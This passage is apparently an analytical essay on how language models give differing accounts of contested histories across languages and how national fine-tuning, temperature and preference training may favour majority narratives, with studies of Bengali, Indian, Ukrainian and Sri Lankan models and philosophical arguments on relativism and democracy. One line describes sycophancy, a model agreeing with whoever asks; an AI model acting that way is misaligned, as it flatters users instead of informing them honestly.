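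A developer's choices can also matter more than the language of a question. Answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, matched the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea in all of Alali and colleagues' tests. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the question's language mattered most for factual questions, but a model's national origin mattered more in disputes involving its own country.

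One result seems to contradict the mechanism. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and passed only answers that acknowledged its self-government. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English, although mainland China produces far more Chinese text than Taiwan does. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suspects that the developers deliberately aimed Beijing's account at foreigners. But the Chinese questions were in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses and mainland China does not, so the script may have steered the model towards Taiwanese text. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, so a model's position need not change with the language.

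### When a language gap is a majority bias

A model that gives each community's account in that community's language does not necessarily favour the majority. For example, one model might give the Israeli account of 1948 in 80 per cent of its Hebrew answers and 20 per cent of its Arabic answers, while another gives it in 90 per cent and 70 per cent. The second model's answers differ much less between languages, but it favours the Israeli account far more. To detect a majority bias, researchers have to measure how often each account appears in every language used in the country, as well as how much the answers differ between languages.

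Most of these studies also compare countries, such as Greece and Turkey, where neither side is a minority within the other's state. Li and colleagues used only the main language of each country, which leaves out most minority languages. The airstrike study comes closer to comparing a majority and a minority within one state, because Kurds are a minority in Turkey and Palestinians are a minority among Israel's citizens.

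The language of a state's majority can be a minority language in a model's training text. Turkish has several times as many speakers as the form of Kurdish that Steinert and Kazenwadel used, while Arabic has about forty times as many as Hebrew. Yet the gap in death tolls between answers in the two languages was almost the same for both conflicts. Like Hebrew, Sinhala is a majority language with a larger rival, since Tamil has far more speakers worldwide. A model that drew on all its text equally might therefore lean towards Tamil or English accounts of Sri Lanka's war more than towards the Sinhalese majority's account.

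Some variation by language is reasonable. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov, and a teacher in Jaffna may want examples that Tamil pupils will recognise. A model can adapt its examples, the names it uses and the level of detail without misleading anyone. But the death toll it gives for an airstrike, or the army it names as responsible for a massacre, should not change with the language. National narratives are harder, because two selections of true facts can lead to opposite conclusions. Guey and colleagues worry most that users cannot know that the same question in another language would have brought a different answer.

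### Asking in the majority's language

Many people from minority groups use the majority's language at school or work. A Palestinian citizen of Israel who asks about 1948 in Hebrew gives the model the same cue as a Jewish Israeli does, and will probably get much the same answer. The studies of language suggest this but do not test it directly, because they vary the language of the question and not the person asking. Researchers could do so by asking a model the same question in Hebrew with and without a sentence saying that the user is Palestinian.

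When rival accounts share a language, the side that publishes more has an advantage. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection that includes English-language articles about Crimea from Russian and Ukrainian state media. Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the recorded facts on most topics in that coverage. One Russian report stated that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one stated that Russia had annexed it. A model trained only on these articles would mostly learn the Russian version, though in practice the rest of the English-language press would probably outweigh it. Hindi has no comparable press abroad, so the account that a Muslim in Delhi gets in Hindi depends heavily on who writes in Hindi within India.

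Switching to the minority's own language helps only if enough people write in it. Guey and colleagues point out that communities with little text online cannot count on a model to bring up their claims even in their own language. Switching also does not help a small community that shares a language with a larger one. Hill-Country Tamils and the Muslims expelled from northern Sri Lanka both speak Tamil, but most Tamil text comes from people with a different history.

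A user can also ask for the missing account by name. In the invention study, 11.2 per cent of answers to open questions gave a single claimant as settled fact, compared with 3.1 per cent when the question named two claimants. A Palestinian pupil who asks in Hebrew about the Nakba is therefore more likely to hear about the refugees than one who asks what happened in 1948. But this works only for people who already know what to ask for. A Kurd educated in Turkish who asked GPT-3.5 about an airstrike on a nearby village might have been told that it never happened, and would have had to ask again in Kurdish to learn that it did.

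## Whether local fine-tuning entrenches the majority's account

One objection to national models is that training a model on a country's own data makes it give the majority's account more often, or more confidently, than it did before. "More confidently" here means that the model states this account as settled fact where it previously mentioned a rival one.

To tell whether local fine-tuning entrenches the majority's account, researchers need to ask a model the same questions before and after the training. Suppose a model fine-tuned on Indian data gives the Hindu nationalist account of Ayodhya in 80 per cent of its answers. The training entrenched that account if the original model gave it 60 per cent of the time, but weakened it if the original gave it 90 per cent of the time. Researchers also need to test a copy of the original model trained on the same amount of text with nothing about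 the country in it, because any further training changes a model's answers. In the Sri Lankan values tests, for instance, some of the improvement came from learning the answer format.

### From a share of the text to all of the answers

Suppose community *g* wrote a share *w*<sub>g</sub> of the training text about an event, and a fraction *p*<sub>g</sub> of that community's text gives account A. A model that has learned the text perfectly will give A with probability

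P(A) = Σ<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub>.

If the majority wrote 75 per cent of the text and always gave account A, and nobody else gave it, the model would give A 75 per cent of the time. If one writer in ten on each side gave the other side's account, the figure would fall to 70 per cent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

A model that followed these probabilities would still give the minority's account to at least one user in four. But developers often make a model favour its most likely answers by lowering a setting called temperature (*T*), which raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 1, odds of 3 to 1 stay the same. At 0.5, they become 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the share of answers that give the majority's account approaches 100 per cent, even if only 75 per cent of the text supports it.

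Fine-tuning changes the mixture. Let P<sub>0</sub> be the chance of account A before training, P<sub>N</sub> the share of the national data that gives A, and λ a number from 0 to 1 for how far the new data displace what the model had learned. The chance afterwards is roughly

P<sub>1</sub> = (1 − λ)P<sub>0</sub> + λP<sub>N</sub>.

If P<sub>0</sub> is 0.4, P<sub>N</sub> is 0.8 and λ is 0.3, then P<sub>1</sub> is 0.52. The average answer moves by only 12 percentage points, but the most likely answer switches from the minority's account to the majority's.

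The same formula can give the opposite result. If most of the model's original training text about the country already came from the majority, P<sub>0</sub> might be 0.9. Fine-tuning on national data with a P<sub>N</sub> of 0.75 would lower the chance of the majority's account to about 0.86. So national data entrench the majority's account only if they favour it more than the original text did. Few people outside the developer know what that text contained.

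The wording of a question also affects which account a model gives, because it is a clue to who is writing. If minority writers use a certain word six times as often as majority writers, including it in the question shifts the odds of the majority's account from 3:1 to 1:2. Many texts also report both accounts, and a model can learn to do the same. The 100/0 outcome is therefore a limiting case in which the question is neutrally worded, the answer is short, and the temperature is zero.

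### What pooling the judges does

Preference training can add to the skew when the starting model is not neutral, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Say national text has left a model with odds of 3 to 1 for account A, and three quarters of the judges also prefer A. If β, the setting that holds the model close to its starting point, is 1, training multiplies the two sets of odds and the model ends at 9 to 1. It then gives A 90 per cent of the time, although the starting model and the judges each favoured A only 75 per cent of the time. If nothing holds the model to its starting point, even a 51 per cent majority of judges would make it give their preferred answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of the minority's answer *preference collapse*.

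Recruiting equal numbers of judges from each side would not correct a skew that came from the text. If the judges split evenly, their odds of 1 to 1 would leave the model's odds at 3 to 1. If the starting model gave the minority's account 1 per cent of the time, even judges who preferred that account by 3 to 1 would raise it only to about 3 per cent with β at 1. A smaller β would let those judges' preferences outweigh the starting model's skew, but it would also give more weight to judges who favoured the majority.

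Xiao and colleagues checked the starting odds in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When a model wrote two answers to the same prompt, it often gave one of them almost all the probability, while the scoring rule fitted to human judgements was much less lopsided. They suspect this is partly because longer answers are less probable, so the lopsidedness need not reflect opinions. The human judgements were about chatbot answers in general. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that preference collapse most affects groups that are poorly represented in the preference data. That fits the formulas, but nobody has measured it for communities with rival histories.

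Collapse can be avoided. Xiao and colleagues replaced the term that keeps a model close to its starting version with one that rewards varied answers, so that in theory a 75/25 split among judges produces a 75/25 split in answers. This made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, so they limited the matching to answers that the starting model was reasonably likely to give. The limited version reduced the mismatch between model and judges by 29 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent in OPT-1.3B, but it might not help a minority account that the starting model almost never gives.

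Pooling also affects how the judges' preferences are combined, because the scoring rule contains no record of who the judges are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the developer has not recorded which groups the judges belong to, the standard method in effect combines their preferences by Borda count. Under this voting system, each voter gives an option one point for every alternative they rank below it.

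A Borda count can reject the answer that most judges rank first. Suppose judges compare three answers about Sri Lanka's war: the Sinhala nationalist account, the Tamil nationalist account, and an attributed answer, which gives both and says who holds each. A first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none. All Sinhalese judges rank their own side's account first and the attributed answer second, while all Tamil judges rank the attributed answer first and their own side's account second. If the Sinhalese are a share *s* of the judges, the Sinhala account averages 2*s* points and the attributed answer 2 − *s*, so the Sinhala account wins only if *s* is above two thirds. The attributed answer would therefore win with 60 per cent Sinhalese judges, but the Sinhala account would win with 74 per cent, the Sinhalese share of the population. If the Tamil judges instead put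 their own account first and the attributed answer second, the Sinhala account would win with any share above half.

### Thirty-eight Bengali models

The formulas assume that a model absorbs the content of its training data in proportion, but an audit of Bengali models suggests that actual fine-tuning is less orderly. About 70 per cent of Bengali speakers are Muslim and 28 per cent Hindu; by nationality, 57 per cent are Bangladeshi and 34 per cent Indian. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, studied sentiment analysis, in which a model scores a text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found 19 public datasets of labelled Bengali text and used each to fine-tune two older base models: mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which was built for Bengali.

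The researchers gave the resulting 38 models sentences that differed only in signs of identity. In one pair, both sentences stated that water is an important part of the environment, but one used *pani*, the usual word in Bangladesh, and the other *jol*, the usual word in India. One model scored the first at 0.98 and the second at 0.11.

Overall, 61 per cent of the models favoured Muslim identities and 24 per cent Hindu ones. On nationality, 50 per cent favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26 per cent Indian ones. The table gives the number of models that favoured each identity.

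| Base model | Muslim | Hindu | Neither | Bangladeshi | Indian | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 11 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| BanglaBERT | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

On religion and nationality, more models favoured the larger group than the smaller one, as the mixture argument predicts. But about a quarter favoured the smaller group, and the same dataset sometimes pushed the two base models in opposite directions. Das and colleagues conclude that BanglaBERT was generally less biased, which suggests that training a base model on the local language can help. On nationality, BanglaBERT's models split almost evenly. On religion, fewer BanglaBERT models than mBERT models favoured either group, but 12 of the 14 that did favoured Muslims, compared with 11 of 18 for mBERT.

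It is also unclear which group should count as the majority, because a lean towards Muslims favours the majority in Dhaka but a minority in Kolkata.

Das and colleagues found no significant link between a model's bias and the backgrounds of the people who made its dataset. This is weak evidence that backgrounds do not matter, because developers of only 12 datasets answered the survey and none of them reported being Hindu or Indian. The study therefore could not compare Hindu or Indian developers with Muslim and Bangladeshi ones.

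The audit also can't compare the models' bias before and after fine-tuning, because neither base model can score sentiment until somebody trains it to. With thousands of sentence pairs, very small differences in score count as bias. In a comparison of only the positive or negative labels, religion made a consistent difference in 12 of the 38 models.

Training on Indian languages may also teach a model about large groups but little about small ones. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested five older models on 313 pairs of sentences about communities in Goa, a small state on India's west coast. It measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotype than to the same sentence about another group. In English, the two models with the most Indian-language training showed stronger stereotypes about groups known across India, such as Hindus and Catholics, than about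 local ones, such as the Render, who tap palm trees for toddy. The differences were 16 and 20 percentage points, while a third model, mBERT, showed almost none. The lack of a stereotype does not itself harm the Render, but a model with no associations for a community is unlikely to know its history.

### How closely chatbots match Asian opinion

To measure the effect of national training, researchers also need to know how well ordinary chatbots represent a country's communities without it. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including India and Sri Lanka. It scored how closely the probabilities a model gave to the answer options matched the public's answers, with 100 per cent being a perfect match. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2 per cent on questions that did not mention religion and 90.2 per cent on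 those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9 per cent.

A model can score 90 per cent and still miss a minority view entirely. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the public splits 75/25 between the first two. A model that put all its probability on the first would still score about 92 per cent, because the method treats neighbouring options as close. The drop on religion also depends on the measure. On two other measures, GPT-4o-Mini did about equally well on religious and other questions, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones.

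The comparison is with each country as a whole, so the evidence about minorities comes from a different test. GPT-4o-Mini chose the more plausible of two scenarios about Indian religious groups, and the researchers used its choices to rate each group, much as chess players are rated from their results. A positive figure in the table means that a group's rating was higher for negative scenarios than for positive ones.

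| Group | Negative rating minus positive rating |
|---|---|
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Buddhists | +4.3 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Sufis | −10.1 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

Hindus, the majority, had the most favourable result, and Sunni and Shia Muslims had the least favourable. But Sikhs and Christians are also minorities, and their results were closer to those of Hindus than to those of Sunnis, so being outnumbered cannot be the whole explanation. Stereotypes in the training text probably matter too.

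Gemma 3's answers to religious questions about Sri Lanka were closer to public opinion when Shankar and colleagues asked in Sinhala instead of English. One measure of the distance fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but another fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. This may not have helped minorities, because a model can get closer to national opinion by moving towards the views of the Sinhalese majority and away from everyone else's.

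### What is known about national models

Some evidence suggests that local training has too little effect to entrench anything. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones, including some that the Indian models were built from. It used the World Values Survey, questions about everyday customs, and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones, and some were further away than the models they were built from. An average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's were.

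The researchers blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. *Sarvam-M*, Sarvam AI's account of fine-tuning the open French model Mistral Small for India, fits that explanation. The company started from public collections of prompts, mostly in English, and used other models, including DeepSeek R1, to write the answers. It identified about 5 per cent of the examples as needing an Indian context, such as those about customs, daily life or local schools, and regenerated their answers with a prompt that "induces the desired bias". It does not list disputed history among the topics.

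About a third of the examples were in Indian languages. Of these, 28 per cent were in Hindi and 8 per cent in each of nine other languages. Urdu, the mother tongue of some 50 million Indians, most of them Muslims, was not included. But Sarvam AI mainly translated existing prompts, so adding Urdu would have taught the model more Urdu without necessarily teaching it any Muslim community's history.

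National models also differ from one another. *IndRegBias* (2026) tested whether models could recognise social media comments prejudiced against people from particular Indian regions. The Indian model Sarvam-M scored 0.56, the same as a general model an eighth of its size. Krutrim-2, also Indian, scored 0.72, close to the best model's 0.73.

The closest study to a direct test concerns the war in Ukraine. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models made from it: Lapa and MamayLM, adapted for Ukrainian, and Saiga, adapted for Russian. For each of ten disputes, the models had to divide 100 per cent between the Russian state's claim and the opposing position. Two of the Russian claims were that Ukrainians and Russians are one people and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime.

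Lapa, a model adapted for Ukrainian, rejected the Russian claims least firmly, though it should have rejected them most firmly if fine-tuning entrenched the local account. On the detailed prompts in Russian, it gave the position opposing those claims an average of 50.5 per cent, compared with 70 for the original Gemma and 78 for Saiga. Even in Ukrainian, Lapa averaged 12 points below the mean of the four models. MamayLM, also adapted for Ukrainian, scored 77.5 on the Russian prompts, so fine-tuning Gemma for Ukrainian raised the score in one model and lowered it in the other.

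Kamińska and Klynina did not examine the training data, but they suspect that Lapa's contained little political argument, while Saiga's included Russian-language writing that rebuts these claims. Fine-tuning had little effect on the answers to some questions. When asked about Crimea in Russian with the detailed prompt, all four models answered against Russia's position exactly 75 per cent of the time, perhaps because so many legal documents cover the subject.

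The percentages are unreliable. Gemma's output described the evidence that Ukrainians are a distinct nation as "significantly stronger" but gave that position 35 per cent. A more conversational prompt produced 75 per cent. The study also covers only ten disputes and one base model, and it compares two states at war rather than a majority and a minority within one country. It is still good evidence against assuming that a national model will reproduce its nation's account.

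No published study appears to have tested a national model before and after training on the histories of that country's minorities. In India, *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers stereotypes about caste, religion and region, but not rival accounts of the past. For Arabic, *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026) had teams build systems that detect which side a writer takes on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, a different task from testing which side a model takes in its own answers. *Introducing DictaLM* (2023) warns that its Hebrew model was trained on text that nobody had screened for bias, but does not measure how this affects the model's accounts of 1948. *Taiwan LLM* (2023) checked cultural knowledge with a small handmade set of questions. Ko's later test covered Taiwan's relations with China, not the island's indigenous peoples.

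### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could compare existing pairs, such as Mistral Small and Sarvam-M, since both are open. But Sarvam AI also trained its model in mathematics and programming, so a change in its history answers could have several causes. It would be better to start with one open model and make four versions of it, each trained on the same number of examples:

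- one with national data as developers normally collect them;
- one with national data in which each community supplies an equal share;
- one with general text in the same languages and nothing about the country;
- one with national data about uncontested matters, such as food and festivals.

The effect of ordinary national data is the percentage of the first version's answers that give only the majority's account, minus the same percentage for the third version. If the percentage rose as much in the second version as in the first, the communities' unequal shares of the data would not be the cause. A rise in the fourth would suggest that a model can learn the majority's history from the majority's recipes. Since chance affects every training run, the researchers should train each version several times.

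Historians from each community would write the questions, including those from groups such as the Muslims expelled from northern Sri Lanka, whose account neither large community usually tells. Some questions should have undisputed answers, as a check. Cocu and colleagues' Romanian statements are a useful example because they mix disputes over Transylvania with matters on which the answers agree in every language. Each question would need a neutral version and a version in each community's own terms, all in each of the country's main languages.

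Open questions matter most because, as Sun and colleagues found with peoples divided by a border, a model can contain information that it leaves out of its answers. Asking both open and direct questions would show whether training had erased the minority's account or only made the model less likely to mention it unprompted. The researchers should also collect both the most likely answer and many answers sampled at an ordinary temperature. The mixture argument predicts that as the majority's share of the data rises from, say, 40 to 90 per cent, the sampled answers will shift gradually, while the most likely answer will change abruptly at some point.

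People from every community would then read the answers without knowing which version produced them. They would record which accounts each answer included, which came first, what names it used, and whether it attributed each view to those who held it. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share of answers giving the majority's account would take about 360 independent answers from each version. The researchers would need a large set of questions, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

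A rough first test would take little work. Muthugala and colleagues already have three models from before and after training on Sri Lankan values, and could ask each one, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, how the war began and how it ended.

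## The case for following the national majority

Some people would call it a success if that test showed that local training makes a model give the Sinhalese majority's account more often. They would argue that a model built for Sri Lanka should answer as most Sri Lankans would, and that a company in California has no right to correct them. They can appeal to cultural relativism, democracy or national self-determination. These arguments have different premises, so refuting one would not necessarily refute the others.

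### Relativism

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits protested in a text that appeared as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights*. European and American powers had long justified ruling other peoples by calling them backward, and Herskovits feared that a declaration based on Western values would be used the same way. He argued that nobody had found a way to rank cultures, and that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive".

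A relativist could apply this to a language model in four steps:

1. Societies disagree deeply about right and wrong (descriptive relativism).
2. A moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the standards of some group (metaethical relativism).
3. Outsiders should not override a group's standards (normative relativism).
4. For a national model the group is the country, so the model should follow the country's standards.

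The claim that societies disagree is the easiest to defend, though people often overstate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that some moral disputes rest on beliefs about facts. People who condemn homosexuality because they expect God to punish it might stop if they lost that belief. Calling a belief typical of a culture also means treating some members' opinions as authoritative and ignoring the rest. A relativist can reply that some disagreements would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. The philosopher David Wong thinks so, because societies that share values such as individual rights and the general good rank them differently. This more modest claim is hard to deny, but it is as true of communities within a country as of countries.

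David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, bases the case for relativism on two observations: people have lived by incompatible moral norms, and nobody has shown that one set is valid for everyone. Disagreement alone would not be enough, since people also disagree about death tolls, which have a correct answer. But if centuries of argument have not shown any set of norms to be valid for everyone, perhaps none is. A sceptic could accept both observations and conclude instead that nobody knows what is right, which would give an AI model no reason to side with anyone.

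Metaethical relativism also has trouble with dissenters. If an act is wrong only when a society's standards condemn it, someone who challenges those standards seems mistaken by definition, as opponents of slavery would have been in a society that accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the usual reply that a society's fundamental standards matter more than its current opinions. Americans who opposed slavery, for example, could appeal to values their opponents already professed. But this reply doesn't cover reformers who rejected the fundamental standards themselves.

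Even if metaethical relativism is true, it covers only moral judgements, and most of its defenders accept objective truth in the natural sciences. Relativism therefore gives a model no reason to change its estimate of how many civilians died in Sri Lanka in 2009, whatever most Sri Lankans believe.

The step from relativism to non-interference has a well-known flaw. Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, called the popular version "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". People who hold it think that "right" can only mean right for a given society, and conclude that interfering with other societies is wrong. But "wrong" in that conclusion is meant to apply to every society, a sense they have already ruled out. If a society's own standards require it to spread its values abroad, relativism gives it no reason to stop.

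Wong's repair adds a separate moral principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, assuming those others were rational and well informed. An American company might have no reason that a Sri Lankan family would accept for advice that puts a daughter's career ahead of her parents' wishes. This is a good argument for following local norms in everyday advice. But the principle also applies to interference by compatriots. If well-informed Tamils would reject every reason for restricting how they mourn their war dead, a model should not tell them that the restriction is right, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Colombo.

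Herskovits himself saw the danger of deferring to oppressive states. He wrote that a people's underlying values could restrain a government that denied its citizens a say or tried to conquer its neighbours, because a political system is "only a small part" of a culture. The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) read this as a reference to Nazi Germany and argue that a strict relativist would have kept out of Germany's affairs. In a reply to the American Anthropological Association, the anthropologist Julian Steward likewise argued that anthropologists must either tolerate everything or say where tolerance ends. The Association eventually chose to set limits. It endorsed human rights in 1999, and its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) gives members a duty to stand with groups whose rights others violate.

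Herskovits's remark about political systems also matters to AI developers. If a government's politics are a small part of its people's culture, a model can repeat the government's line without having learned the culture.

### Whose standards?

The final step of the argument treats the country as the group whose standards count, which makes the national majority right by definition. Suppose a user asks whether Sri Lanka's constitution should give the majority's religion the foremost place. In the Centre for Policy Alternatives' polls, most people accepted this in 2018, so by this standard the Tamils who disagreed were wrong. By 2022 most people preferred that no religion have the foremost place, so the same Tamils had become right without changing their minds or offering a new argument.

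A relativist who wants something steadier than a poll could look to standards that the whole society has agreed to follow, but Sri Lanka's 1972 constitution, the obvious candidate, lacked that agreement. The main Tamil party walked out of the assembly that drafted it after the majority rejected the party's proposals on language. Even the party's agreement might not have been enough, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, weaker parties may have prudent reasons to accept a bargain that has no moral authority over them.

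If the relevant group is the community, the model gets contradictory instructions. In 2018, most Sinhalese but few Tamils accepted a foremost place for the majority's religion. The model could try to match each user's community, but many people belong to several. A Sinhalese Catholic belongs to one community by ethnicity and another by religion, and relativism does not determine which should prevail.

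If each person sets the standard, the contradiction disappears because the model agrees with whoever is asking. AI researchers call this sycophancy and try to train it out of models. Letting each person set the standard also removes any reason to follow the national majority.

The model could instead report that most Sinhalese hold one view and most Tamils another. People who reject relativism could accept that report too, because it is a factual statement about opinion. Relativism therefore supports following local norms that both communities share, such as how to address a teacher, but it gives no reason to favor one community's view when they disagree.

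### Democracy

People who share a state have to settle some matters together even when they disagree. The democratic argument is that if each person's view counts equally, the fair way to settle these matters is by majority, and it does not depend on a theory of moral truth. What schools teach about the nation's past is one such matter, so a model that the state provides to schools should give the account that the majority has chosen. Otherwise, unelected historians or AI engineers would choose it.

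One objection is that a country can leave school history to its communities. Belgium's Dutch-, French- and German-speaking communities, for example, run separate school systems. A democrat can reply that Sri Lanka needs a common syllabus more than Belgium does, because its communities recently fought a war and separate schools might teach their pupils to resent each other. That is a fair reason for common schooling, but it is a better argument for a syllabus the communities can share than for one the largest community prefers.

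Majority rule also treats people as equals only if today's losers have some chance of winning later. Defenders can point out that opinion does change, as it did when enough Sinhalese came to accept singing the national anthem in both languages. But people can change their minds about another community's claims only if they hear those claims. A model that told every pupil only the majority's story would weaken the process that makes the majority's decision fair.

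The weakest premise is that a majority can settle an account of the past. In 2007 Israel's education minister, Yuli Tamir, approved a textbook for Arab primary schools that mentioned that Palestinians call the war of 1948 the Nakba. Two years later, under a new government, her successor, Gideon Sa'ar, had the passage removed. Both ministers answered to an elected parliament, and deciding what eight-year-olds study was part of their job. They could decide whether the book mentioned the name, but no vote could change the fact that Palestinians used it before, during and after those two years.

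A defender of majorities might use a proof by the French mathematician Condorcet to argue that majority opinion is at least evidence of what happened, but the proof is unlikely to help with a national conflict. In 1785 Condorcet showed that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. People who learned about a war from the same textbooks and broadcasts have not judged independently, and many have a motive to believe the version that clears their own side.

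Supporters of majority rule can give up the claim about facts and still argue that the majority may choose among true accounts. School hours are limited, so someone must decide which events to teach, where to begin and how much time to spend on each. An elected government has more right to make those choices than an AI company. This is the strongest version of the argument, and it gives a government some authority over a model it provides to schools, for instance over which topics a lesson covers and in what order.

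A chatbot, however, does not have to fit its answers into a school timetable. If a pupil asks what else happened in 1948, it can answer without taking time from other lessons. A common examination requires a common syllabus, but a model can still discuss what the syllabus leaves out. The argument also applies only to public services, because a parliament's right to set the school syllabus does not extend to the books adults read or the chatbots they use at home.

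### Self-determination

In *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), the political philosopher Yuli Tamir defended a people's right to a public life that expresses its own culture, and distinguished this from the individual's right to take part in government. People can vote in fair elections and still feel like strangers in a public sphere that expresses another culture. David Miller made a related case in *On Nationality* (1995), arguing that a shared public culture gives citizens the trust they need to make sacrifices for each other, and that a nation's members may reasonably want to preserve that culture.

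Applied to AI, the argument starts from the claim that a people is entitled to run its own cultural life, including telling its own history. A foreign company that decides how a model presents that history takes over part of the people's role. On this view, the state represents the people, so the model should follow the account the state endorses.

Sri Lanka is an example of this reasoning. The Morning's *SL AI research team trains working Sinhala LLM* (2026) describes how engineers, most of them from the University of Moratuwa, built a Sinhala model from Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta. The newspaper calls dependence on foreign AI a risk to privacy, national security, "cultural framing" and continuity of service, because companies in the United States or China control the training data, the safety rules and "the off-switch". A Sri Lankan institution could host a local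 model, inspect it and keep it running whatever a foreign company decided.

The practical benefits are considerable. The original Llama used an average of 91 tokens per Sinhala sentence. The team added about 35,000 Sinhala tokens and reduced the average to 23, so the model can process about four times as much text with the same computation. In a blind evaluation, the new model scored 4.5 out of 5 on Sinhala prompts, compared with 1 for the base Llama. The evaluation did not include the best current chatbots, and it measured whether answers were fluent and useful, so it does not show how the model describes the civil war.

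Critics could object that a people has no right to control what foreigners say about it. A British historian may write a history of France without asking the French. Supporters of sovereign models can answer that a book is one of many, whereas one company's model might answer questions from most of a country's pupils, officials and patients. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, quotes the founder of a Hong Kong company that trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000 on the danger of being "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off". The supporters' answer is strongest where one foreign supplier dominates, and weaker where people can choose among several models, including open ones that nobody can switch off once they are downloaded.

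Local ownership also does not remove foreign influence on content. The Sinhala model was built on Llama, which had learned from Meta's training text, and the team based its own datasets on Hindi ones. Gordon mentions that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built a Saudi company's Arabic model. Supporters can reasonably reply that partial control is better than none, but whoever fine-tunes such a model has to check which accounts of the past it already contains.

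The claim that the state speaks for the whole people is the weakest part of the argument. The Morning's article argues on behalf of Sri Lanka but never mentions Tamil, which is also an official language. It counts more than 20 million Sinhala speakers in a population of 21.8 million, although only about 16 million people are Sinhalese. The higher figure may include people who speak Sinhala as a second language. A Tamil who uses Sinhala at a government office would count as a speaker, but might not want the model to rely on Sinhala sources for the history of Jaffna. Tamir's principle would not help the state here, since she gives every nation, including those without a state, the right to a public culture.

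Miller is more willing to defend majorities. He accepts that national stories contain myths, and thinks it may be unreasonable to give up a false belief that supports valuable relations among citizens. But he also wants a nation's identity to come from open debate among all its groups, so his defense of myths does not extend to every comforting national story a model might tell. For example, a myth that unites the Sinhalese by blaming the Tamils would not support good relations among all Sri Lankans.

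Supporters of national control also reply that a foreign developer's choice is an imposition too. Sri Lankans can vote out their government but not the board of an American company. A model that no government has adapted still has a moral outlook. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested moral reasoning in six languages and found that it was mainly utilitarian, judging acts by their consequences, in all but Hindi. The researchers concluded that models rely more on generalisations from their training than on the norms of each culture. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that chatbots give Indians and Nigerians more individualist advice than surveys suggest they would want.

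The reply refutes the view that the foreign default is neutral, but it does not show that the state should decide instead. A Hill-Country Tamil has no more power to replace a government that the majority supports than to replace an AI company's board, so under national control outsiders would still decide for that person. National control may even be worse, since the state has police and a direct interest in how people remember the war.

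### What OpenAI lets countries change

OpenAI has tried to compromise by letting governments adapt a global model within fixed limits. OpenAI (2025) announced a programme called OpenAI for Countries and promised customised chatbots "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". It published the rules in February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), which also described a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

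Some of the limits apply wherever anyone uses OpenAI's models. The *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models behave, calls these limits "red lines". They forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, the exclusion of groups and the erosion of civic participation. Wong and other philosophers have defended a similar position in ethics, that every society must meet a few requirements but can vary within them.

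For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localisation may change the language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the company to remove something from an answer in these products, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Balance requires more than accuracy, because a model can give a one-sided history of 1948 in which every sentence is true. But the policy gives no test for balance, so it is hard to tell whether a localised answer that began with the UN partition plan and left out the refugees would break the promise.

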